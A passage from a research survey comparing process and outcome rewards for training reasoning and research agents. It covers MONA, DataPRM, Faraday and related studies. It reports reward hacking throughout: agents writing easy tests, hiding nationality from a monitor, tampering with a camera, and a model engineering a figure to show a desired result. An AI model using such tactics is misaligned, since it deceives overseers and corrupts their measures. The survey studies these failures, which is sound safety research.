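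Using step scores as training rewards brings a further problem. Reinforcement learning normally adds rewards up, which *Stop Summation* identifies as the main reason models learn to game process reward models. Suppose a sound solution has three steps that score 0.9 each, and a flawed one has five steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The flawed solution has the higher sum, 3.7 against 2.7, even though one of its steps is almost certainly wrong. In the paper's experiments, training on sums collapsed at the very beginning. Judging a solution by its worst step avoided the collapse, since the flawed solution then scores 0.1 and the sound one 0.9. The best model, trained by also mixing in 10% of rewards based on checked answers, solved 82.5% of the problems in AMC23, a set of competition questions.

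### DeepSeek's reasons for leaving process reward models out

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of its reasoning model R1 and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists DeepSeek's reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a model to score the steps also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", where the trained model earns high rewards in ways the developer did not want, and the scoring model needs retraining to keep up.

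*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a first version, R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not first train R1-Zero to imitate examples of reasoning, because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would explore.

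R1-Zero shows that outcome rewards can be enough for a large gain in mathematics. It doesn't show that process rewards would have done worse, because the report doesn't compare it with a matching model trained on process rewards. The first two reasons apply even more strongly to research, where a step may have no agreed right answer. But reward hacking can also occur when a learned model judges final answers, which is why DeepSeek avoided such judges in reasoning tasks. For general requests, where no rule could check the answer, it did use a learned model of human preferences, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. A research agent could exploit a model that grades its papers, just as it could exploit one that grades its steps.

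*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) goes further and replaces learned step scores with checks a program can run. In the blood-sample project, a program could check that the code for choosing genes reads only the training patients' data, but not whether the neural network was worth twelve runs. *VeriGate* (2026) acknowledges that learned step scores have improved credit assignment and learning efficiency, but warns against relying on them as the main reward.

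R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, accepting a slight drop in performance to make the reasoning easier for people to follow.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compared five rewards on GSM8K with a very small model of 0.5 billion parameters. The process reward is the share of the model's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions that run much too long. The outcome reward is the usual 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the other three are weighted mixtures of the two. The study measured accuracy on 1,319 test problems. For some versions of the model, another language model also judged whether the reasoning was valid on 45 of those problems.

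| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | not reported |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |

The process reward gave the highest accuracy and the least valid reasoning, although Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that it improved both. The model trained on it wrote long solutions that repeated steps or contradicted themselves. Each line could match a reference calculation while the whole made no sense. Reasoning was much better when the reward also included a small outcome component. The researchers trained each version only once, so they can't tell how much of the ten-point gap in accuracy comes from chance differences between runs. Their process reward also overlaps heavily with an outcome reward, because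 the last calculation in a reference solution normally gives the answer.

Combining process and outcome rewards also worked well in *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026), where a system has to call on the right specialist agents before it reaches a conclusion. With one small model, training on outcomes alone lowered the accuracy of these calls from 10.5% to 8.2%, while rewarding both calls and outcomes raised it to 45.5%. The combined reward also led to higher final accuracy than the outcome reward in four of six settings.

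Other work confirms that a right answer is weak evidence of good reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) studies models that write a critique of two responses before choosing the better one. The models often chose correctly after an invalid critique, though their wrong choices almost always came with flawed critiques. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) documents models that reach correct answers on science benchmarks by guessing a candidate and verifying it instead of deriving it. The paper conjectures that outcome rewards encourage this, because a correct guess earns the same reward as a derivation, but it does not test this by training models under different rewards.

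Uesato and colleagues' finding that right answers can come from faulty reasoning has therefore held up better than their finding that step and outcome feedback lead to nearly equal accuracy. Step feedback led to higher accuracy in Lightman and colleagues' study, in Palandye and colleagues' study and in most of the clinical settings. But Palandye and colleagues' process-only model shows that rewarding steps does not guarantee sound reasoning.

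### Ought's argument for supervising steps

The case for process supervision rests on safety as well as accuracy. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argues from three premises that it is safer.

The first premise is that outcomes are often unavailable. Feedback on a forecast of a vaccine's effects over decades, or on a policy for AI, can't wait for the result. Outcomes are plentiful for tasks such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation, so AI trained on outcomes will tend to improve at those first. Yet people often trust work without having seen results from similar work. Ought's example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. The premise applies to some research fields more than others. A machine learning experiment may give a result in an hour, while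 a theory of how to control future AI systems may be untestable until those systems exist.

The second premise is that rewarding a measured outcome encourages gaming. Any practical measure is a proxy that can't fully separate good work from work that only seems good. If corrupting the measurement is easier than doing the work, a capable enough system trained on that measurement will eventually corrupt it.

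The third premise is that people can oversee steps they understand. If each part of a system has a clear role, and people approve it because they can see why it serves that role, the system doesn't need a final score, which it could exploit. This depends on dividing a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, which Ought calls the fundamental problem. A literature review divides fairly well, since someone can check whether a study was randomised without knowing the review's conclusion. Choosing the next experiment is harder to separate from the rest of the task, because the experiment's value depends on what the researcher will do with the result.

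Critics can object that supervising steps lowers performance. Ought concedes that training a whole system on one metric will almost always raise that metric more than supervising its steps will, and that in computer vision and language such systems have beaten more structured ones. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chips, where a system can learn good layouts from measurements of power and area, while supervising its steps would require detailed expert knowledge. They argue that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback suits the rest. Supervising steps therefore lowers performance most on tasks where outcomes can be measured well.

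A step can also look better than it is. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* encountered this problem when looking for an automatic way to score critiques. The measure that agreed best with human annotations on 49 examples used recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model's critique covers. But recall tended to cause reward hacking in training, so the paper used a different measure. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a bad step is usually easier to detect than a bad plan spread over many steps, provided the developer makes the steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate. In research, though, a very small step may be impossible to judge without the plan it belongs to.

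The third premise also fails if outcomes influence the judges. An overseer who has seen which projects succeeded may start to approve whatever successful agents do, including steps that exploit the final test. Prediction markets have a similar problem. If traders foresee that an agent will exploit the test, they will bet on a high score, and an overseer who relies on the market price will reward the exploit without knowing it exists.

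Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, makes a related distinction for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. Output-focused evaluation examines a piece of research, while process-focused evaluation examines what produced it. The "process" here is broader than the steps of one project because it includes the AI system and how its developers trained it. Most real evaluation combines the two. For example, a reader may trust a surprising result partly because the experiment is convincing and partly because the laboratory has a good record.

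How well people can evaluate research output depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith calls research conceptual if neither experiments nor formal proofs help much in judging it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual in this sense because people could test its predictions. Humans have to evaluate conceptual research mainly by thinking about it, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak method.

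A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that people can usually verify an AI's claim that a paper is missing something specific, but that even in checkable research they can't verify its claim that nothing is missing. The commenter's example is two measurements of how long the brain takes to reabsorb a neurotransmitter, one of about 1 millisecond and the other of about 10. Repeating the experiments would confirm both numbers, but someone would still have to suspect that one method measures something else. Carlsmith replies that an experiment could probably test that suspicion once someone raised it, and that developers face the same difficulty when they want AI to suggest better model designs.

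Evidence about the system that did the work may not be enough either. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) criticises a plan in which developers first confirm that their research agents are not pursuing hidden goals, then let the agents build the safety case for each new generation and take over more of the research.

### MONA, a test of the argument

MONA tests whether approval of single steps can remove the incentive to game a measured result. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows from it. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how much it will help later:

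$$\text{ordinary: } \max_{a_i}\; r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T\right] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \max_{a_i}\; r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

Here $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward for action $a_i$, $r_i^{A}$ is the overseer's approval, and $T$ is the last step. Optimisation covers only one step, but the agent can still make long-term plans if the overseer approves of them.

Suppose a research agent first designs a validation test and then builds a model to be scored on that test. The overseer slightly prefers a representative test to an easy one, but doesn't realise how much the easy one would inflate the model's score.

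| Choice of test | Approval now | Later score | Credit in ordinary RL | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.80 |
| Easy | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.65 | 0.75 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the easy test, whereas MONA favours the representative one without requiring the overseer to detect any cheating. But MONA would also favour the easy test if the agent could describe it persuasively enough to raise the test's approval to 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but does have an incentive to influence its current approval.

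They compared the two methods in three small environments, giving both methods the same rewards in each.

| Environment | Intended behaviour | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write good tests, then code that passes them | Wrote correct but overly easy tests, then poor code | Wrote better code |
| Loan decisions | Summarise an application without nationality, then decide from the summary | Conveyed nationality in a form the monitor missed | Decided without nationality |
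| Blocks on a grid | Push one block into a hole | Interfered with the camera and collected the reward twice | Pushed one block |

The first two environments use a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and have two steps each. In the programming task, another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The model given ordinary training earned more of the reward the developers measured, but its code did worse on separate high-quality tests. The pattern held over ten training runs of each method.

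For the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues generated data in which nationality always predicted the right decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent given ordinary training scored higher than should be possible without using nationality, yet the monitor flagged almost no violations. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not. In one run they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were broadly the same. The monitor's penalty therefore had little effect on what the agents learned, and the difference between the methods came from how far ahead each optimised.

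The ordinary agents also received feedback on their first step, but they still gamed the result. Process supervision inside ordinary reinforcement learning rewards steps that look good and also lead to a high score later, so it can teach an agent to hide what it is doing. For safety, limiting how far ahead the agent optimises can matter as much as scoring each step.

The experiment also shows how approval scores can reintroduce outcome rewards. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the approval score for the summary with the result a fixed copy of the decision-maker got when it finished the task. The agent soon learned to pass nationality to the fixed copy, even though it was still optimising one step at a time. Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM score steps in essentially this way. Developers can use such labels to see which steps lead to high scores, but the labels also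 reward steps that set up an exploit.

A range of options lies between a human's forecast and a full replay. The safest judge approves only steps that would help a plan the overseer could complete themselves. A less restrictive judge predicts how useful a step will be if the agent continues, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right choice most often. Simulating the rest of the project gives the agent more freedom but restores some of the incentive to exploit whatever determines the simulated score.

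### What MONA gives up

How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect approval leads to the best possible policy, and that if approval equals the result an expert would get from the next state, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert.

In the earlier example of the new and established methods, the reference agent chose at random and succeeded 65% of the time. If approval reflects the reference agent's chance of success with each method, the new method gets 0.5 and the established one 0.8. A MONA agent then picks the established method and succeeds 80% of the time, which is better than the reference agent but less than the 100% it could achieve by calibrating the new method. If the overseer knew that the agent would calibrate the new method, the overseer would give that method a 1 and the agent would pick it.

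Approval doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. In the grid environment, the researchers added noise to the approval and found that an agent could still do the task if it optimised a few steps ahead instead of one. But looking further ahead also made tampering with the camera more likely. No simple rule gives the right number of steps, because looking further ahead doesn't always lead to a better result. The paper constructs a case in which an agent that optimises one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that optimises two steps ahead loses 91.

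MONA also does not prevent single-step exploits. The programming agent could still write code that merely reproduces the expected test results. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered the risks of existing systems limited. They advised against using MONA for those systems and recommended better monitoring first.

Another test, in which pairs of agents competed in repeated auctions, gave no clear result. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude. The agents tried collusion but settled into normal bidding, which was also the outcome with MONA, so there was no stable exploit for MONA to prevent. The researchers attribute this to the longer episodes and to several agents learning at once. Research projects also have long episodes, but the language-model tests that succeeded had only two steps.

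### From small tasks to research

Outcome rewards can reinforce bad steps, and experiments in mathematics probably understate this weakness. A wrong step in a word problem usually makes the answer wrong, so rewarding correct answers also teaches a good deal about correct steps. In the blood-sample project, by contrast, a careless reading of a noisy result did no visible harm and even earned the reward. Uesato and colleagues expect process and outcome feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than in other fields, where undesirable behaviour can help to produce a highly rated outcome.

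Process feedback is also easier to give in mathematics than it would be in research. Palandye and colleagues could compare each calculation with a reference solution, and Uesato and colleagues' annotators could see the correct solution. A new research project has no reference solution. The gap between process and outcome feedback in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to the gap in research, which could be larger or smaller.

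The mechanisms in these experiments are more likely to carry over to research tasks than the numbers. If a final test has an exploitable flaw, an agent that optimises a whole project has a reason to prepare the exploit early, however many steps the project takes. Experiments on research tasks are still needed to find out how often a research agent would find such an exploit, and whether an expert's foresight is good enough to replace the final result.

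## Research agents given feedback on their steps

Data analysis is closer to research than word problems are, and it is still quick enough for large experiments. An analysis agent gets a question and some data files, then works in steps, writing a piece of code and reading its output in each one. Most steps are execution rather than research decisions, but the agent still has to choose what to examine and notice when a result can't be right. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) built DataPRM, a process reward model for such agents.

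### Silent errors and penalties on exploration

Qiu and colleagues first tried three existing process reward models on part of DABStep, a benchmark of data-analysis questions. The language model Qwen3-235B answered each question up to 16 times, and each reward model picked the attempt whose steps it scored highest. One of them, ThinkPRM, raised accuracy from 32.67% for a single attempt to 40.00%. But none of the three beat majority voting, which picks the most common answer without using a reward model.

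One kind of mistake the reward models made was missing silent errors, where code runs without an error message but gives a wrong result. In one case, an agent mapping deforestation risk around proposed roads reported that it had drawn a 5.5 km risk zone. The program confirmed that it had saved the map, but the zone wasn't on it, and the reward model marked the step as correct. The 78% accuracy in the blood-sample project was also a silent error, which the agent found only by running a sanity check. A reward model that only reads the code and its output can't make up for a check the agent didn't run.

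The reward models also penalized exploration. An agent that opens an unfamiliar file may guess a column name, get an error message and use the message to find the right name. Qiu and colleagues collected steps like this from attempts that ended in a correct answer, and the reward models often scored them as if they were fatal errors. A search guided by these scores discards attempts that would have recovered.

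### A judge that runs its own checks

DataPRM is a language model with 4 billion parameters that works much like the agent it judges. It reads the record so far and the new step, writes its own code, runs it on the same data and checks the result. It can repeat this several times before giving a score and a reason. It can also query other models about images and long documents, so it could detect that a zone is missing from a map. Its earlier scores and reasons stay in the record, so a problem it finds in one step can inform its judgement of the next.

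The score has three possible values. A sound step that advances the solution gets 1, and a mistake that leads to a dead end gets 0. A mistake that the agent can correct, such as a wrong column name, gets 0.5. Qiu and colleagues justify these values with a formula:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,G + \tfrac{1}{2}\,I$$

$G$ is 1 if the step makes progress on the task, and $I$ is 1 if it gives useful information about the data. The step with the wrong column name makes no progress but is informative, so it gets 0.5. In research, a well-designed experiment that rules out a hypothesis would also get only 0.5, unless the judge counts that as progress.

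DataPRM scores a step after the code has run, so the score can take into account the step's immediate result but not the final one. This works when a step takes seconds, but an expert who waited for the result of a long experiment could not save the time spent on it.

### Who labelled the steps

Qiu and colleagues trained DataPRM on more than 7,000 labelled examples. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, assigned the final labels, although Qiu and colleagues describe the labelling as "expert annotation". People revised some of the data files and checked the explanations for each category of error, which then went into DeepSeek's instructions as examples. They also spot-checked 100 labels and agreed with 86.

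The labelled attempts came from Qwen3-235B, which tried each question four times. The researchers kept a question only if the four final answers were not all the same, since disagreement suggests that the question is hard enough to be informative. This selection didn't require knowing which answer was right. They also tried three ways of filtering out doubtful attempts, but each made DataPRM slightly worse at choosing among 16 attempts. Its accuracy on DABStep was 39.3% to 40.0% with a filter and 40.9% without one. The researchers suspect that filtering removes useful variety along with the errors.

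### Choosing among attempts

The paper's abstract reports that DataPRM improves results by 7.21% on ScienceAgentBench, a set of tasks from scientific papers, and by 11.28% on DABStep, but it gives no baseline for either number. If the gains are in percentage points, the starting scores were about 18% and 30%, which would fit a single attempt with no judge. DataPRM's gains over other ways of choosing among 16 attempts are much smaller.

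| Way of choosing among 16 attempts | ScienceAgentBench | DABStep |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 23.08% | 38.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge | 24.36% | 36.89% |
| Qwen3-235B judging its own attempts | 24.36% | 39.77% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 20.51% | 29.11% |
| GenPRM | 20.51% | 34.22% |
| DataPRM | 25.64% | 40.89% |

The test used only 78 ScienceAgentBench tasks because the researchers left out those that involve training models. DataPRM solved 20 of them and majority voting solved 18, a difference that could easily be luck. The gain on DABStep is more reliable but still modest, at 2.9 points over majority voting. More impressively, DataPRM did slightly better than Qwen3-235B judging itself, with about 1/58 of the parameters.

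The mathematics reward model's accuracy on DABStep fell from 31.33% when it chose from eight attempts to 29.11% when it chose from 16, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong attempts that it scores highly. DataPRM's accuracy rose from 39.77% to 40.89% with the same increase in attempts.

Qiu and colleagues tested which parts of DataPRM mattered by removing them. A version that only reasoned in text and gave two-valued scores reached 38.89% on DABStep with 16 attempts to choose from. Writing code without access to the data gave no improvement, but running code on the data raised accuracy to 39.77%, and adding the three-valued score raised it to 40.89%. Each of these two changes added about one point. The text-only version still beat GenPRM by more than four points, which suggests that training on data-analysis examples contributed more than either change. Running code helped more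 when there were only four attempts to choose from, raising accuracy from 33.78% to 36.67%.

### Training with step scores

Qiu and colleagues also used DataPRM to train a smaller analysis agent with reinforcement learning. Half of the reward came from the outcome and half from the average of the step scores. If DataPRM's score for the last step disagreed with the outcome, they replaced that score with the outcome.

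Three invented attempts at the same question, each with five steps, show how this works.

| Attempt | Step scores | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong column name, then a correct answer | 1, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| The same, but with an error in the last step | 1, 0.5, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Fatal mistake in the second step | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

An outcome reward would give the two failures the same score. The training method compares four attempts at each question and reinforces the better ones. If all four fail, the agent learns nothing from the question under an outcome reward, whereas step scores still rank the failed attempts.

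*Stop Summation* found that adding up step scores could make training collapse. Averaging them is less open to padding but doesn't prevent it. The third attempt could still raise its reward from 0.10 to 0.30 by inserting five trivial but correct steps before the mistake.

On two further data-analysis benchmarks, DABench and TableBench, the trained agent answered 78.73% and 64.84% of questions correctly. An agent trained on outcomes alone scored lower on both, though its scores appear only in a chart. With outcome rewards alone, the training reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps and the agent's outputs became less varied. With step scores added, the reward kept rising and the agent was more likely to get at least one of three attempts right. Qiu and colleagues conclude that step scores encouraged more thorough exploration. They didn't train an agent on step scores alone, so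 the result supports adding step scores to an outcome reward, but not replacing that reward with them.

### Mixed results on other scientific tasks

Two other projects compared step scores with outcome rewards on tasks closer to science. In *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer science questions using code and web searches. They labelled 86,314 steps automatically, used most of them to train a process reward model and kept the rest to test it. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write research proposals. Each agent takes up to five actions, such as searching the literature, simulating a debate between researchers or challenging an assumption.

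| Task | Outcome reward | With step scores |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory protocols | 68.7% | 69.6% |
| Chemistry questions | 65.2% | 68.9% |
| Questions on molecules and proteins | 40.2% | 54.6% |
| Proposals: predicted citations | 29.9% | 26.2% |
| Proposals: originality | 56.3% | 61.6% |
| Proposals by a simpler agent: predicted citations | 24.9% | 2.1% |
| Proposals by a simpler agent: originality | 46.6% | 6.5% |

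The first three rows are from Zhao and colleagues, and step scores helped in all of them. Their labels count any code that fails to run as a wrong step, even if the agent learns something from the error message. DataPRM's labels treat such exploration in the opposite way. Both projects report gains over outcome rewards, so their results don't show how harshly a judge should treat failed code.

Zhao and colleagues also did not let their judge run code, because scientific tools can be slow. On steps that used such tools, an untrained judge was right 51% of the time from reading alone and 86% of the time when it could run the code. But running the code took an average of 283 seconds per question, mostly spent waiting for outside services such as a protein database. Their trained judge was right 76% of the time without running code, and took less than a second. In research, checking a step can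 require a new experiment, so a judge would have to choose which steps to test.

The proposal agents are closer to making research decisions, because they choose which direction to explore. A language model gave each action one score for opening a new direction and another, in hindsight, for how much it contributed to the finished proposal. The percentages in the table show how often the agent's proposal beat a reference proposal reconstructed from a funded project. Models judged these comparisons too, and one of them was trained to predict citations. Nobody carried out the research, so the scores don't show whether the ideas would work.

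Step scores made the main agent's proposals more original but lowered their predicted citations and narrowed the range of research types. Kargupta and colleagues therefore kept the outcome reward as their default. Step scores removed most of the benefit of training for a simpler agent, which had the same actions but no setting for how adventurous each one should be. The researchers conclude that step scores work only if the agent has clearly different ways of being creative. Another possibility is that the simpler agent learned to earn exploration points in ways that made its proposals worse, but they don't test this.

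### Labels generated by rules

Zeng and colleagues come closer to labelling the research decisions themselves. They sort 24 types of decision into six groups, which cover the state of the project, the quality of the evidence, the next action, the overall strategy, the agent's own operation and when to involve a person. Their benchmark, RD-Bench, tests ten of these types with 200 cases each. A case describes a project's question, hypotheses, method, experiments, evidence and claims, then asks the model to choose one option from a short list, such as continuing, modifying, branching or abandoning a line of research. A program generated all 2,000 cases and determined the right answers from explicit rules.

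The researchers trained a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on 750 cases from two research fields and tested it on 500 cases from a third. It chose the rule's answer 89.4% of the time. A version given the question but not the state of the project scored 27.8%, so the model uses the project description. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a far more capable general model, scored 36.4% with the full description. Random guessing would score about 30%.

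| Decision | Small trained model | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Is the evidence sufficient? | 100% | 34.0% |
| Should the project stop? | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continue, modify, branch or abandon? | 96.7% | 26.0% |
| Which of four actions comes next? | 72.0% | 34.0% |

These results show that a small model can learn the rules from examples, but not that it has good research judgement, which depends on whether the rules are good. Suppose a rule counts the evidence as sufficient once three experiments agree. A model that learned this rule would score 100% and still approve three runs of the blood-sample project that all had the same data leak. Testing the model on a new field doesn't help much, since the rules presumably stay the same.

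DeepSeek's low score may mean that it is poor at research decisions, or that the rules don't match what a sensible judge would choose. In a small check, Zeng and colleagues had an independent model answer 60 cases from an earlier version of the benchmark, covering three types of decision, without seeing the labels. Its answer matched the rule's in 15 cases (25.0%), compared with 23.0% expected by chance. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 16% to 37%, but even 37% is low. Human researchers would have to answer the same cases to show whether the model or the rules are wrong.

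The benchmark could still help test whether a model can apply a policy that a laboratory has already agreed on. The small model also gives each option a probability, which Zeng and colleagues use to produce shortlists. These contain 1.5 options on average and include the rule's answer 97.1% of the time, so an agent could pass the uncertain cases to a person.

### Feedback while the agent works

Feedback can also change what an agent does on the current project without any training. Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, using agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. They gave each agent 50 tasks and scored its reports against detailed lists of criteria written by experts. The agent then revised each report after either reviewing its own work or receiving advice on its research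 strategy, such as which kinds of sources to look for.

| Model | First report | Own review | One round of advice | Two rounds of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

One round of advice raised scores by 8 to 15 points, while agents that reviewed their own work searched more but hardly improved. A second round was less reliable because the agents rewrote the whole report each time and lost good material. In its second revision, GPT-4.1 met 219 criteria it had previously missed but failed 281 it had met. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept more of its earlier text and sources and continued to improve.

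Advice also couldn't help when the agent failed to find the evidence. In a financial task, the agent followed a suggestion to use quarterly filings but couldn't find a key figure. The calculations that depended on it failed, and the score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

The feedback in this study is less process-based than its name suggests, because the model that wrote the advice never saw the agent's searches. It inferred what had gone wrong in the research from a list of the criteria that the finished report had met or missed, which new research would not have. The next report was scored on the same criteria. Sabharwal and colleagues told the model not to repeat them, but its advice still contained information about what the test rewards.

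Agents may also ignore good advice if it requires a change of direction. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that train a small language model to do better on a benchmark. In 1,338 recorded attempts, the agents changed their basic strategy in only 74 of 3,557 transitions between training runs. The researchers then gave an agent a second AI model that evaluated its results and made suggestions. The agent adopted all 22 suggestions about execution, such as how to tune a setting, but none of the 21 about strategy. The evaluator still helped, since removing it lowered the average score from 48.6% to 38.0%.

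Direct instructions from a person worked better. Lim and colleagues took one run on each of three benchmarks, went back to a point partway through, and told the agent to switch to a specific alternative strategy. With the same remaining budget, the agent did better than the original run on all three, by up to 17.44 points. When they only asked it to reconsider its strategy, it kept the old one every time. The researchers chose the moment and the alternative, so the result shows that better strategies existed, not that people can reliably find them. Having a person review the plan before the first training run was less effective, because the agent changed its initial strategy but then stuck to the new one just as firmly.

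The way feedback is presented may also matter. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which AI reviewers identified the flaws that human experts considered most serious, such as hand-picked examples. But the reviewers listed these flaws among many minor points, and the agent gave all the points similar weight.

Developers have started to train models specifically to recognise when to change course. *RIVO* (2026) gives a web research agent a component that decides after each turn whether to continue or try another route. To produce the training data, GPT-4.1 reviewed 32,351 turns with access to the correct answers. A reviewer who knows the answer can see that a search will fail before the agent could reasonably know, so the labels partly reflect hindsight. The method also requires questions with known answers.

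### No training on experts' step labels

No published study appears to have trained a research agent on human experts' labels of its research steps. DataPRM's labels came from a language model. Zeng and colleagues used rules to label steps, and Zhao and colleagues used automatic checks and repeated attempts to reach a known answer. *COGTRL* (2026), which trains models to propose scientific methods, uses the language model o3-mini to score each step. The gains in these studies are therefore evidence for step feedback in general, but not for the value of expert judgement.

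Experts have labelled agents' steps for other purposes. For *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts independently labelled every step of each recorded attempt by general tool-using agents, and they agreed on 89.1% of steps. The labels form a benchmark for testing judges, and the tasks are not research projects. *RIDAR* (2026) includes 60 records of research agents, in which human annotators marked breaches of research integrity and cited evidence for each. Half of the records came from tasks based on the annotators' own papers, so they knew those subjects well. But they read each record to the end before judging it, and they were looking for misconduct, not deciding whether an experiment was worth running.

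Many systems could collect more suitable labels during normal use. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, describes systems that pause after the literature review, the choice of hypothesis or the experiments so a scientist can comment on or correct the work. If developers saved each correction with the state of the project at that moment, they would have an expert's judgement of a research decision, made before anyone knew how the project would end.

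## Research agents trained on their results

Training on results needs no step labels, but it needs a result that a program or a model can score repeatedly. Faraday, a research agent from 2026, reproduces figures from published papers, and a language model grades each attempt. MIRA-AC, another 2026 agent, works on problems where a program can measure progress.

### Faraday and its judge

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built 310 tasks from 100 papers. For each task, they removed one results figure from a paper, and the agent has to reproduce it by running the experiment. The 242 training tasks come from machine learning papers, and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to other sciences. The agent has an hour and one seventh of a graphics processor, so it often has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the paper's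 claim.

Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter model that is instructed not to write code. It delegates all programming to GPT-5.5, a far larger model, so most of what Faraday can learn is about research decisions, such as what to test, how far to scale down, and whether to accept the code GPT-5.5 returns.

The reward comes from a rubric, a scoring guide that Claude Opus 4.7 writes for each task without seeing the original figure. A judge, which is also GPT-5.5, then gets the original figure, the code and the full record of the attempt. Like DataPRM, it can run code to check the work. It averages five scores between 0 and 1: how closely the figure resembles the original, how well it supports the paper's claim, how faithfully the experiment follows the paper's method, how the computing budget was used, and scientific integrity. A perfect copy of the figure with no experiment behind it should earn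 points for resemblance and few for anything else.

To check the judge, Falck and colleagues asked 19 people who had PhDs or were working towards them to rank attempts at ten tasks. They also tried a simpler judge that used the same prompt for every task. Agreement between two rankings ranges from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

| Rankings compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 |
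| Two runs of the simpler judge | 0.46 |
| Two people | 0.30 |
| Rubric judge and people | 0.19 |
| Simpler judge and people | 0.15 |

The comparison used tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, so both judges probably agree with people more on ordinary tasks than they did here. When the judges ranked a pair of attempts differently, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, but that lead could be due to chance (p = 0.109). The rubric's clearest benefit is consistency, since averaging three of its scores leaves about as little noise as averaging eight from the simpler judge. This consistency helps training, but it doesn't show that the rubric judge's scores are correct.

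The rubric judge scored Faraday higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. Its average test score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Rewriting GPT-5.5's prompt automatically over 24 rounds hardly narrowed the gap.

The same judge supplied the reward in training, so some of Faraday's lead could come from learning to produce what this judge scores highly. In a blind comparison, people ranked Faraday above both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, where chance would give about 14. But the comparison included only cases where the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 above both rivals. It therefore shows that people often agree with the judge about Faraday's clearest wins, but not that they prefer its work on average.

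### Did rigour emerge on its own?

According to *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Inherent's summary of its own work, training made Faraday a more rigorous scientist. One task was to train a small network to produce a periodic signal. When the network's training failed, Faraday's coding agent tried to build the network by hand. Faraday stopped the agent and worked out how to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, used the starting values and extra training objectives to push its network towards the desired signal, then selected a saved version that showed the result.

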